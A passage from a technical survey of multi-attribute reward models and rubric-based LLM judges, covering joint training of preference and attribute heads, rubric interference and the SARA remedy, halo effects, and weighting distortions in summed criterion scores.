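In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared ArmoRM with Skywork, a single-score reward model of the same size, by computing directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in each model. The cosines between these directions ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork. Four directions can all be at right angles to each other in 4,096 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain these overlaps. They may partly reflect a general difference between good and bad responses that all four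 qualities share.

Nadaf also listed the ten components of each network that contributed most to the reward for each quality. The lists overlapped less in ArmoRM, where two qualities shared 43 to 67 percent of their combined components, than in Skywork, where they shared 82 to 100 percent. But a component's contribution did not predict how much the reward changed when Nadaf replaced that component's output, so the lists are weak evidence of which components the model needs for each quality.

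Developers have since moved largely to other designs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains single-score models on pairwise preferences, and also trains generative reward models that write a critique before scoring. Rubric judges are another option. ArmoRM scores 66.5 and Skywork 71.8 on the newer RewardBench 2. Researchers still use HelpSteer2, but sometimes without its separate attributes. For instance, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) reduces it to pairs of a better and a worse response.

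### Training preferences and attributes together

Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case that heads on one backbone help each other. In their model, SMORM, training adjusts the backbone along with the preference head $w_0$ and the attribute heads $w_1, \dots, w_K$. If $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the hidden states of the preferred and the rejected response, and $y_k$ is the rating for attribute $k$, the loss is

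$$-\,\mathbb{E} \log \sigma\big(w_0 \cdot (h_+ - h_-)\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (w_k \cdot h - y_k)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The two terms can use different prompts and responses, which matters because detailed ratings are scarcer than preferences.

Their first theorem links the two kinds of score. Let $\delta$ be the average of $h_+ - h_-$. If all the heads have reached their optimum, then for every response

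$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \cdot h \;\ge\; c\,(w_0 \cdot h) - \varepsilon, \qquad c = \frac{\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k w_k \cdot \delta}{w_0 \cdot \delta}.$$

The constant $c$ compares the average gap in mean attribute score between preferred and rejected responses with the average gap in preference score. The main assumption is that the attribute gap isn't negative, meaning that preferred responses tend to have better attribute scores. A high preference score then guarantees at least a certain average attribute score.

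The guarantee can be very weak. The error $\varepsilon$ grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of $h_+ - h_-$ shrinks, and that eigenvalue is close to zero if the hidden states vary mainly along a few axes. Zhang and colleagues assume that the matrix has full rank and justify this by saying the hidden dimension exceeds the intrinsic rank of the data, but that would make the matrix singular. The proof also replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, which gives the same direction for $w_0$ only under some distributions of hidden states. The theorem would also hold for heads fitted to a frozen backbone, so it doesn't show that training the heads together improves either one.

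The second theorem addresses that question. It uses the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the network's parameters $\theta$. For $n$ responses $x_i$ and ratings with noise variance $\sigma_k^2$, adding the attribute heads changes it to

$$I_{\text{joint}} = I_{\text{preference}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n\sigma_k^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta s_k(x_i)\, \nabla_\theta s_k(x_i)^\top.$$

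The added matrices have no negative eigenvalues, so extra attributes never reduce the information. In large samples, the covariance of the estimated parameters is proportional to the inverse of the information matrix, so the covariance and the prediction error due to limited data both shrink or stay the same. The same argument applies to attribute predictions, because preferences also provide information about the parameters that the attribute heads use.

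Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit to positive correlations between the attributes and overall quality. But the formula squares the gradients, so an attribute whose gradients point the opposite way would add just as much information. This is consistent with the cosine test, because the cosine describes a step during training, while the Fisher information describes how precise the final estimate is.

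The proof also assumes there is no interference from a shortage of dimensions. A prediction's expected error consists of squared bias, variance and irreducible noise. Extra attributes reduce the variance, but if the network is too small to represent them all, they also add bias. Zhang and colleagues set the bias to approximately zero by assuming sufficient optimization and model capacity. Their theorem therefore explains why extra attributes should help a network large enough to represent them, but it doesn't cover smaller networks.

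### What joint training achieved

The table gives average RewardBench scores, where guessing would score about 50. For the attribute heads, the score uses the mean of all attributes.

| Model and training data | Preference head: alone | Preference head: joint | Attribute heads: alone | Attribute heads: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 preference examples, UltraFeedback ratings | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
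| Gemma 2B, 40,000 preference examples, HelpSteer2 ratings | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 preference examples, UltraFeedback ratings | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 preference examples, HelpSteer2 ratings | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training improved both kinds of head in every row. However, the joint model was trained on two datasets and each separate model on only one, so part of the gain may come from more data. Another experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model avoids this problem by deriving the preference pairs from the attribute ratings. Adding the preference head still raised the attribute heads' score from 51.3 to 56.8 with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0 to 56.3 with UltraFeedback. The separate models were barely better than guessing, though, so the baseline is very weak.

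Response pairs that share a style but differ in key information give more direct evidence of whether the correctness head predicts correctness, which RewardBench doesn't check. The average normalized gap between the head's scores for the better and worse responses was 0.00 in the attribute-only model and 0.43 after joint training. Joint training also reduced the variance of the gap in complexity from 1.29 to 0.11. The preferences apparently taught the shared backbone to detect errors that the 20,000 rated responses had not.

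The benefit extended to policy training. GPT-4o preferred responses from policies trained with SMORM's preference head to responses from policies trained with an ordinary preference model in 71 to 76 percent of comparisons.

On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, however, the score of the Mistral model's attribute heads fell from 65.1 to 61.0 in the run with UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the attribute loss. With a weight of 10, the preference head did slightly worse than one trained alone, and with a weight of 0.01, the attribute heads did slightly worse than separate ones. This is consistent with a joint step being harmful only when one gradient is much longer than the other.

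### Whether adding attributes has lowered accuracy elsewhere

Evidence from other models that joint training does harm is thin. *MENLO* (2025) compares language models trained to judge how native-like a text reads, either on four qualities together or on each one separately. Joint training did about as well as separate training on every quality except localized factuality, which was already the hardest before training. These models write their judgements and have no separate heads, so the result is weak evidence about heads that share a hidden state.

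In image generation, *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) found that one network for all preference dimensions was about as accurate as a separate network for each. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) reports that training on images and video together raised overall accuracy by 5.3 percent compared with training on images alone. That gain came from adding a task, and adding another attribute of the same responses may have a different effect.

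*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) comes closest to varying the number of attributes. A model with 19 attributes scored 63.9 on RewardBench 2, and one with 5 scored 54.6 after training on a similar amount of data. But the 5-attribute model learned only from part of UltraFeedback, while the 19-attribute model used a broader mixture, so the gap could come from the variety of the data.

Developers can also train a separate model for each attribute and combine the models afterwards. *LexReward* (2026) fine-tunes one legal reward model for each of three dimensions, all from the same starting weights $\theta_0$. The cosines between the resulting weight changes $\tau_d$ were low, so *LexReward* adds the changes to get a single model with weights $\theta_0 + \sum_d \lambda_d \tau_d$. Low cosines make the changes less likely to cancel each other, but they do not guarantee that the merged model preserves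 every score, because a network is not linear in its weights.

### Low correlation and independence

Designers sometimes try to prevent interference by choosing attributes that overlap little. For *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called Similar, which scores each step an AI agent takes on a computer or phone. It has five attributes:

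- helpfulness, which measures how much the step contributes to completing the task
- odds of success, the share of simulated continuations that succeed
- efficiency, which measures how much the step shortens the remaining path
- task relevance, which GPT-4o judges as 0 or 1
- coherence with the previous step, which GPT-4o also judges as 0 or 1

Like ArmoRM, Similar has linear heads and a gating network. Miao and colleagues tested which attributes were useful by letting different combinations guide an agent's choice of actions:

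| Attributes used | Success on Android World (%) | Success on WebArena (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 20.6 |
| Helpfulness only | 32.5 | 26.1 |
| Coherence only | 30.9 | 21.0 |
| All except helpfulness | 33.1 | 33.9 |
| All except coherence | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| All five | 35.4 | 38.2 |

Adding an attribute raised the success rate in every combination the researchers tested. On Android World, using all five attributes raised it by 5.0 points, less than the 6.0-point sum of their separate gains. On WebArena, the increase was 17.6 points, more than the 13.7-point sum. These figures measure how useful the combined reward is, but they are not enough to tell whether learning coherence made the helpfulness score less accurate, because the researchers did not report each score's accuracy with and without the other attributes.

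The five attributes are not all independent, although Miao and colleagues take the correlations between them, all below 0.47, as a sign that they are. Two attributes are independent only if knowing one gives no information about the other. Under the paper's definitions, odds of success is above zero exactly when at least one simulated continuation succeeds. Helpfulness has one sign in those cases and the opposite sign when none succeeds. Knowing the odds of success is therefore always enough to determine the sign of helpfulness, whatever the correlation between the two.

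Several moderate correlations can together concentrate much of the variance on one axis. If every pair of five attributes had a correlation of 0.47, that axis would account for 58 percent of their total variance, and the participation ratio would be about 2.7, compared with 5 for uncorrelated attributes. How the heads affect one another in training depends on the gradients, so correlations between ratings don't determine it.

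### Reading the reward from sparse features

Another approach is to separate the features before computing a reward. The model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, called SARM, takes the hidden state from the middle of a language model and converts it into a list of features 16 times as long. Only the strongest few are kept active: 192 out of 65,536 for a hidden width of 4,096. The reward is a weighted sum of these features,

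$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The researchers first train the autoencoder on general text. They then freeze its encoder and use preference pairs to train the output weights and the layers below.

In one experiment, researchers multiplied the weight of a single safety-related feature by a constant to test whether they could change one preference without affecting others. Rewards for good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, and the distribution of all other rewards barely moved. This is encouraging, but changing a feature's weight $w_i$ can only affect responses in which that feature is active. The test therefore shows that this feature was seldom active in the other responses. It doesn't show that the feature's activation is unaffected by other qualities of a response.

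On RewardBench 2, SARM scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for Skywork, which trained on similar preference data. SARM did better on mathematics, following precise instructions, staying focused and handling ties, but worse on factuality and safety. A version with a randomly initialized layer in place of the trained encoder scored 68.4, so the sparse features helped accuracy. Increasing the number of features from 8 to 32 times the hidden width made almost no difference in a smaller model, with scores between 62.5 and 63.9. These results don't show whether the gain came from less interference.

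Other projects use sparse autoencoders to inspect reward models. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features in an existing reward model, and *IR$^3$* (2026) splits a reward into contributions from individual features to find which features a policy exploits. Such a breakdown is useful only if the features are labeled accurately. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), the features that separated 1,000 high-reward solutions from 1,000 low-reward ones mostly reflected whether the solution was complete, not how good the reasoning was.

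### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have trained reward models with different numbers of attributes and different hidden widths on responses whose true attribute values were known. The comparison between 19 and 5 attributes also changed the data, and ArmoRM's backbone was frozen, so its attributes could not interfere with each other during training.

Such an experiment could distinguish a shortage of dimensions from conflicts during training. If every attribute had enough data and accuracy on the existing attributes still began to fall well before the number of attributes reached the hidden width, the cause would have to be the training or the earlier layers.

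## How a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on the others

When a judge scores the whole rubric in one call instead of one criterion per call, it reads all the criteria together and writes its verdicts one after another, so each criterion can affect the verdicts on the others. Researchers can't observe this effect directly in implicit aggregation, where the judge returns only a single rating. If the judge returns separate verdicts, they can measure the effect by changing the list of criteria while keeping the response the same.

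### The invariance an ideal judge would satisfy

Let $\mathcal{M}(c, R)[r]$ be the verdict on criterion $r$ when the judge reads conversation $c$ and the list of criteria $R$. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* defines an ideal judge as one for which

$$\mathcal{M}(c, R)[r] = \mathcal{M}(c, R')[r]$$

for all lists $R$ and $R'$ that contain $r$. The paper proposes four tests of this condition:

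| Test | Change to the list | Verdicts to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | From one criterion to the full list | Alone and in the full list |
| Subsetting | From a short list to a longer one that contains it | In the short and the long list |
| Reordering | Same criteria in a different order | Across several orders |
| Unrelated criteria | Extra criteria from other conversations | Before and after the addition |

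The researchers used three datasets. HealthBench marks each criterion as met or not met. ResearchQA has science questions with up to eight criteria each, rated from 0 to 4. FLASK has general instructions and always uses the same three skills, including factuality and readability, rated from 1 to 5. The judges were Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. No list had more than ten criteria. The test set was a tenth of each dataset, or about 50 conversations for HealthBench.

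The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B. A full match means that every verdict on a response stayed the same.

| Test | HealthBench: same verdict (%) | HealthBench: full match (%) | ResearchQA: same score (%) | ResearchQA: full match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 88.7 | 36 | 72.0 | 25 |
| Reordering | 90.0 | 42 | 74.0 | 22 |
| Unrelated criteria | 89.2 | 42 | 72.6 | 20 |

Qwen3-32B had the best expansion result on HealthBench, but its joint verdicts fully matched its separate ones in only 36 percent of conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 8 percent. Mismatches also occur with short lists of criteria. With only three criteria in FLASK, the Qwen3 models' joint and separate verdicts fully matched 41 percent of the time.

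### How much of the 36 percent is chance

A full match requires every verdict to agree, so even a modest rate of changes makes it rare. If each of ten verdicts agrees with probability 0.887 and the changes are independent, all ten agree with probability $0.887^{10}$, or about 0.30. The observed 0.36 is slightly higher, as we would expect when some conversations have fewer than ten criteria. The paper's results for lists of fixed length allow a cleaner check:

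| Criteria judged together | Agreement per criterion | Full match if changes are independent | Observed full match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.895 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.882 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.884 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The changes therefore look nearly independent, so the 36 percent adds little to the fact that about one verdict in nine changes. For this judge, most of the effect also appears when a second criterion is added. On ResearchQA, the average difference between separate and joint scores keeps growing, from 0.20 points for two criteria to 0.36 for eight.

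Random variation between runs does not explain these changes in verdicts. Every judge agreed with itself on at least 98 percent of verdicts when the researchers repeated an evaluation with a different random seed. At 98 percent, ten verdicts would all match about 82 percent of the time. But repeating an identical prompt is an easy test of stability, especially if the judge always picks the most likely next word, as it did in the main experiments. All three prompt changes in the first results table, including adding irrelevant criteria, altered a similar share of verdicts. Many borderline verdicts may therefore flip under almost any change to the prompt. A useful control would be to reword the instructions for a single criterion. If that also changed one verdict in nine, the other criteria would not be the specific cause.

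When scoring criteria together changes their individual scores, the effect on the reward depends on whether the changes cancel. In one FLASK example, an assistant fills in a blank with a plausible but imprecise term and cites no source. Qwen3-14B gives the answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability when it scores each criterion separately. When it scores them together, comprehension rises to 4 and factuality falls to 2, so the total is still 10. If each verdict on ten equally weighted binary criteria had an 11 percent chance of changing, the normalized reward would typically move by about 0.11, assuming the changes were independent and equally likely to gain or lose a point.

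On ResearchQA, total scores from Qwen3-32B's two modes correlate at 0.91, compared with 0.79 for scores on individual criteria. The correlation is higher for totals partly because questions with more criteria tend to have higher totals in both modes. This effect disappears in GRPO, which compares responses to the same prompt.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also concludes that the order of the criteria can still bias a judge after researchers have corrected the judge's bias towards particular positions on the rating scale. The paper rotates the criteria in two datasets, one of stories with six criteria and one of summaries with four.

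### Whether separate verdicts are more accurate

A changed verdict can be better or worse than the original, and researchers need labels that do not come from the judge to tell which. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared both modes on 1,021 responses with human labels and 5,003 verdicts in all. The responses came from seven benchmarks, divided into nine test sets. In the table, a positive accuracy change means judging the whole rubric at once was more accurate.

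| Judge | Accuracy change (points) | Change without ELLIPSE | Verdicts that differ between modes (%) | Verdicts that differ in an identical rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | 24.3 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 | 11.6 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 | 22.6 | 12.1 |

The last column comes from rerunning the whole-rubric requests for a tenth of the responses. On those responses, the two modes disagreed more often than the identical runs did, by a statistically significant 9.5 points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The judging mode therefore changes verdicts, but a comparison without reruns would have exaggerated its effect. The modes also ran eight days apart, so an unannounced model update could account for some of the remaining difference.

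On average, the changes did not make the judges less accurate. Luna and Gemini each gained about 6 points on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners. With ELLIPSE excluded, no judge's overall accuracy changed significantly. Some judges did lose accuracy on individual test sets. For example, Luna lost 5.3 points on answers to everyday questions and Gemini lost 4.5 on HelpSteer2, though the evidence for both losses is weaker after correcting for the number of comparisons.

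Luna's gain on ELLIPSE was uneven. Accuracy rose from 13 to 31 percent for syntax and from 12 to 26 percent for vocabulary but fell from 45 to 33 percent for cohesion. Luna had scored these essays far lower than the human raters did, and its whole-rubric scores were less harsh on average. A general shift in harshness can improve accuracy on some traits without making the judge any better at telling good essays from bad ones.

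In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve judges compare pairs of responses in seven languages for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They measured agreement with human labels by macro-F1, which weights the three labels (response A, response B and tie) equally. Judging each criterion in a separate call, instead of all of them in one, lowered the average score by only 0.2 points when the judges gave bare verdicts. When the judges had to write a rationale before each verdict, separate calls lowered it by 3.0 points, and all twelve judges did worse. The rationales from separate calls were twice as long. They covered slightly more of the human annotators' reasoning and contradicted it slightly less, but less of their content followed from that reasoning.

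Judging all criteria in one call also affects some judges of text combined with images differently from others. *Multi-Crit* (2025) found that it made GPT-4o worse on every measure, which was not the pattern in other models. The paper predicts that joint judging makes a model more likely to favour the same response on every criterion, because each verdict it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

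Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests to judge the criteria in separate calls, but the cost was only 1.8 times as high for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as high for DeepSeek. Most of the cost came from the text the judges generated, and they had to generate some for every criterion whether the calls were separate or combined.

Accuracy may also be the wrong basis for choosing a mode for training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that more accurate judgements did not always produce better policies. For example, ratings from 0 to 10 led to higher test scores than binary verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate. The ratings gave different rewards to responses that tied under binary verdicts, which gave GRPO more to learn from.

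### Training a judge to match its separate verdicts

Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), the remedy proposed in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, aims to keep the convenience of one call without the interference. It trains the judge to reason about each criterion in a list as it would if that criterion were alone. The judge supplies its own training signal, so no human labels are necessary. Each training step works as follows:

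1. The program shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds unrelated ones. The judge being trained, called the student, then writes a joint evaluation with an analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
2. The program cuts this text into one analysis per criterion and sets aside the verdicts and formatting.
3. A second copy of the judge, called the teacher, reads each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. At every position, it computes a probability for each possible next token.
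4. The main loss measures how far the student's probabilities, computed with the whole list in view, differ from the teacher's. Reducing it makes the student's analysis depend less on the other criteria.
5. A smaller loss applies to the verdicts and formatting. Here the teacher also sees the whole list, which keeps the student from forgetting how to write a structured evaluation.
6. The teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the student's, so the target changes only slowly.

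The training corrects the judge's analysis, on the assumption that the verdict will follow from it. It never directly requires a joint verdict to match the separate one. The table shows the share of criteria on which joint and separate verdicts agreed before and after training.

| Judge | HealthBench (%) | ResearchQA (%) | FLASK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9 → 87.4 | 77.4 → 91.4 | 72.0 → 81.0 |
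| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 → 90.3 | 76.8 → 90.0 | 72.2 → 80.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 → 88.1 | 72.0 → 88.0 | 70.1 → 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3 → 83.0 | 71.1 → 85.3 | 60.9 → 72.2 |

Agreement improved in every case except Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where full matches stayed at 36 percent. The researchers suggest that this judge was already fairly consistent and that binary verdicts provide a coarser training signal than ratings. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-14B started only slightly lower and ended higher. With about 50 test conversations, a difference this small could also be due to chance. On lists of exactly eight criteria, Qwen3-32B's full matches rose from 35 to 42 percent.

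The benefit carried over to new material. After training only on ResearchQA, Qwen3-14B agreed with itself on 82 percent of FLASK scores, more than after training on FLASK. Results were weaker when the judge reasoned freely before answering, with full matches on ResearchQA rising only from 22 to 29 percent, partly because the program had trouble separating the analysis of one criterion from the next.

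Ordinary fine-tuning on the separate evaluations, joined into one text, made Qwen3-14B about as consistent as SARA did, but it changed 10.8 percent of the judge's separate verdicts on ResearchQA, compared with 7.5 percent for SARA. Both approaches can lose some of the savings from joint judging by making outputs longer. After SARA training, Qwen3-14B wrote 659 tokens per HealthBench conversation, up from 425.

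### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

SARA treats the separate verdict as correct, but it can be worse than the joint verdict. On HealthBench, before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3 percent of criteria when it judged the whole list at once and on 72.9 percent when it judged each criterion separately. Training made its joint verdicts more like its separate ones, and the joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 fell to 73.1 percent. For the other three judges, joint agreement with GPT-4.1 rose by 0.4 to 2.9 points. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so these gains do not prove that accuracy improved.

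One criterion can contain information that a judge needs to apply another. In the bicarbonate rubric, one criterion is whether the response treats the base deficit as a reason for caution. A judge that sees only this criterion may accept a response that recommends 780 mEq if it also contains a general warning. The neighbouring criterion gives the safe dose as about 150 mEq, so a judge that sees both has a reason to reject the response. The invariance condition counts this change in verdict as interference, even though the new verdict is better. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not separate helpful context from harmful interference.

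Writing any necessary facts into each criterion, or giving the judge the reference answer in every call, could preserve the useful information the judge gets from seeing the other criteria. Those criteria would then have less useful information to add, so if their presence still changed the verdict, the change would be easier to interpret as an error.

### Halo and its measurement

A judge's general impression of a response can also affect the scores it gives for individual qualities, which is known as the halo effect. A fluent essay might get a high mark for its argument partly because it reads well. Psychologists have studied this effect in human raters since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920.

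High correlations between scores do not prove halo. Students who argue well often also write clearly, so even a perfect judge would give the two skills correlated scores. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) found correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 between language models' scores for coverage, reasoning and clarity in university assignments. For one model, Qwen, the other two scores explained about 98 percent of the variance in the coverage score. The paper concludes that the three scores largely measure one thing. That may well be true of the scores, but the correlations cannot show whether the judge merged the three qualities or the qualities usually occurred together in the students' work. The same uncertainty affects any aggregation rule that bases its weights on correlations.

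Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to remove the correlation that comes from the essays themselves. In this audit, 12 language models scored 977 Brazilian school essays on five competencies, three times each. Sunkavalli set out the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data. A statistical model first predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency. Halo is then the correlation that remains in the prediction errors. If $z_{nd}$ is a judge's standardized error for essay $n$ on competency $d$, and there are $D$ competencies, the judge's residual halo is

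$$H = \frac{2}{D(D-1)} \sum_{d < d'} \operatorname{corr}_n(z_{nd}, z_{nd'}).$$

A value of zero means that a surprisingly high score on one competency does not, on average, predict the judge's other scores for that essay. The mean for the 12 judges was 0.264, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. By comparison, the raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, and those in the human scores averaged 0.64.

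The planned comparison with trained human raters used English essays with different traits. The humans had an average residual halo of 0.148, so the judges exceeded them by 0.116, barely more than the planned margin of 0.10. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score two sets of the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed all the scores together. This reversed the result:

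| Essay set | Judges: range | Judges: median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In both sets, no judge had more halo than the more affected human rater. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the second comparison was not in the original plan and the measure depends heavily on which other raters are in the analysis. The same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only humans.

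A likely reason is that the statistical model estimates a single overall quality for each essay from all the raters together. If one rater thinks an essay is better than the others do, that rater's errors are positive on every competency, and the formula counts this as halo. The two human raters may disagree with the 11 language models about which essays are good. Residual halo is a better measure than a raw correlation, but it still combines failure to tell the criteria apart with disagreement about overall quality.

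The clearest evidence comes from changing the procedure while keeping the essays and judges the same. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each competency of 125 essays in a separate call. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Scoring all competencies in one call appears to cause about half of the measured halo in these judges. The rest remained even with no other criteria in the prompt, so it may come from the judge's impression of the essay, from disagreement about overall quality, or from skills that the statistical model does not separate.

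### Why this is not a shortage of dimensions

In a multi-attribute reward model, every head reads the same hidden state $h$. A joint judge computes a new state for each verdict. If $e_{<k}$ stands for everything the judge has written before its verdict on criterion $k$, the score is closer to

$$s_k = u \cdot h(\text{prompt}, \text{response}, \text{all criteria}, e_{<k}).$$

The other criteria affect a criterion's score through attention, which lets a token use information from earlier tokens. A longer rubric adds tokens, each with its own hidden state, so the limit on how many independent scores one hidden state can support does not apply to the full set of verdicts.

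The HealthBench prompt puts the conversation, including the response being graded, before the criteria. In models such as Qwen3 and Llama, a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point, so the hidden states for the response are the same whether one criterion follows or ten. Interference between criteria must therefore arise later, when the judge reads the criteria or writes its evaluation.

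Several results are also hard to explain by a shortage of dimensions. Interference appears with just two criteria, and reordering a list changes verdicts even though no criteria are added. SARA reduced interference without making the network wider. In ten ResearchQA evaluations by Qwen3-14B, it lowered the average share of attention that one criterion's analysis placed on another's from 3.9 to 1.4 percent. This is consistent with less information leaking between criteria, although attention patterns alone do not prove what caused a verdict.

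Overlap between two criteria's directions could still make such leaks more harmful. Suppose attention brings information about "applies the formula" into the state from which the judge reads its verdict on "recommends the safe dose". If the two directions overlap, a linear readout along the dose direction would count some of this information as evidence of a safe dose.

To test this, researchers could estimate each criterion's direction from the hidden states just before its verdict, then check whether pairs whose directions overlap more also interfere more. They would need to compare pairs that are equally related in meaning, because related criteria may legitimately influence each other. A stronger test would add a small amount of one criterion's direction to the hidden state, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the verdict on another criterion shifts. If the directions overlap because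 the hidden state has too few dimensions, judges trained on the same data with wider hidden states should show smaller shifts.

Existing comparisons between models offer little support for the last prediction. Agreement between separate and joint verdicts rose from 82 percent with the smallest Qwen3 judge to 89 percent with the largest on HealthBench, but fell from 77 to 72 percent on ResearchQA. However, parameter count only roughly indicates hidden width, and these models may differ in other ways.

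Halo makes several scores vary along a few axes, so it can look like a shortage of dimensions. Mukherjee and colleagues compare such a judge to a low-rank map, a function whose outputs vary in only a few independent directions, but their comparison describes only the table of scores, not the judge's network. In Sunkavalli's test, separate calls to the same networks halved halo, so a fixed limit on what the networks can represent cannot explain the half that disappeared. For the remaining half, the readout test proposed earlier for reward models could show whether the judge's hidden states distinguish competencies that its scores merge.

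## How adding up criterion scores distorts their intended weights

Even if a judge applied every criterion correctly, the weighted sum could still give some criteria more influence than intended. A criterion counts for too much if the judge scores it on a wider scale than the others, or if another criterion repeats it. A sum also lets easy points make up for a failure on the most important criterion, and it gives credit for a criterion even when the condition that makes it valuable is missing.

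### Equal weights and unequal influence

Differences in scale arise when the judge returns a continuous score instead of 0 or 1. Fan and colleagues compute this score as the log probability that the judge answers "Yes" minus the log probability that it answers "No". A positive score means the judge rates the criterion as met, and a larger score means higher confidence.

Let $D_{ik}$ be the score of response $i$ on criterion $k$, and let $Y_{ik}$ be 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Let $t_k$ be the average of $D_{ik}$ over the responses that meet criterion $k$, and $b_k$ the average over those that fail it. The criterion's reward gain is $\Delta_k = t_k - b_k$.

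Each score can then be written as $D_{ik} = b_k + \Delta_k Y_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$, where the residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$ averages zero both among responses that meet the criterion and among those that fail it. A criterion with intended weight $a_k$ therefore has an actual influence proportional to $a_k \Delta_k$.

Now suppose that all $K$ criteria have equal weight and that response $i$ meets more of them than response $j$, so $S_i > S_j$. When we subtract one reward from the other, the baselines $b_k$ cancel. Writing each gain as the average gain $\bar\Delta$ plus a deviation then gives

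$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}.$$

The base signal is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal and there were no residuals. It favours the better response as long as the average gain is positive. The imbalance term compares the gains of criteria that only $i$ meets with the gains of criteria that only $j$ meets, and criteria that both responses meet cancel out.

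This term can reverse a ranking without a single wrong verdict. Suppose a judge is hesitant about calculations and reasoning but very sure whether a response mentions a follow-up blood test:

| Response | Correct calculation | Sound reasoning | Follow-up test | Average | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.5 | −5 | −0.83 | 0.33 |
| Second | −1 | −1.5 | 5 | 0.83 | −0.33 |

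The gains are 2, 3 and 10. The first response meets two criteria and the second only one, which gives a base signal of 1.67. The imbalance term is −3.33, so the second response receives the higher reward. (The last column anticipates the remedy described below.)

Fan and colleagues measured how often two judges ranked such pairs correctly on two datasets with a label for every criterion:

| Judge | Dataset | Correct when imbalance favours the better response (%) | Correct when it favours the worse response (%) |
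|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 99.00 | 86.44 |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 97.24 | 75.71 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 98.08 | 94.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 98.26 | 89.90 |

Some gap is expected, because a negative imbalance term always reduces the margin. The estimates also come from small groups. RubricHub-6 has six responses per prompt, so if only one meets a criterion, that criterion's gain depends heavily on a single score. Any chance error in that score then counts as part of the gain, not the residual.

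### Why equalizing the gains backfires

The obvious remedy is to replace each score with $(D_{ik} - b_k)/\Delta_k$, so that on every criterion, failing responses average 0 and passing responses average 1. Fan and colleagues tried this using the true labels, which would not be available in practice. The table shows the percentage of response groups with every pair in the right order, before and after the change.

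| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Probability of "Yes" | 0 or 1 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3 → 70.3 | 74.6 → 71.7 | 31.4 → 30.7 |
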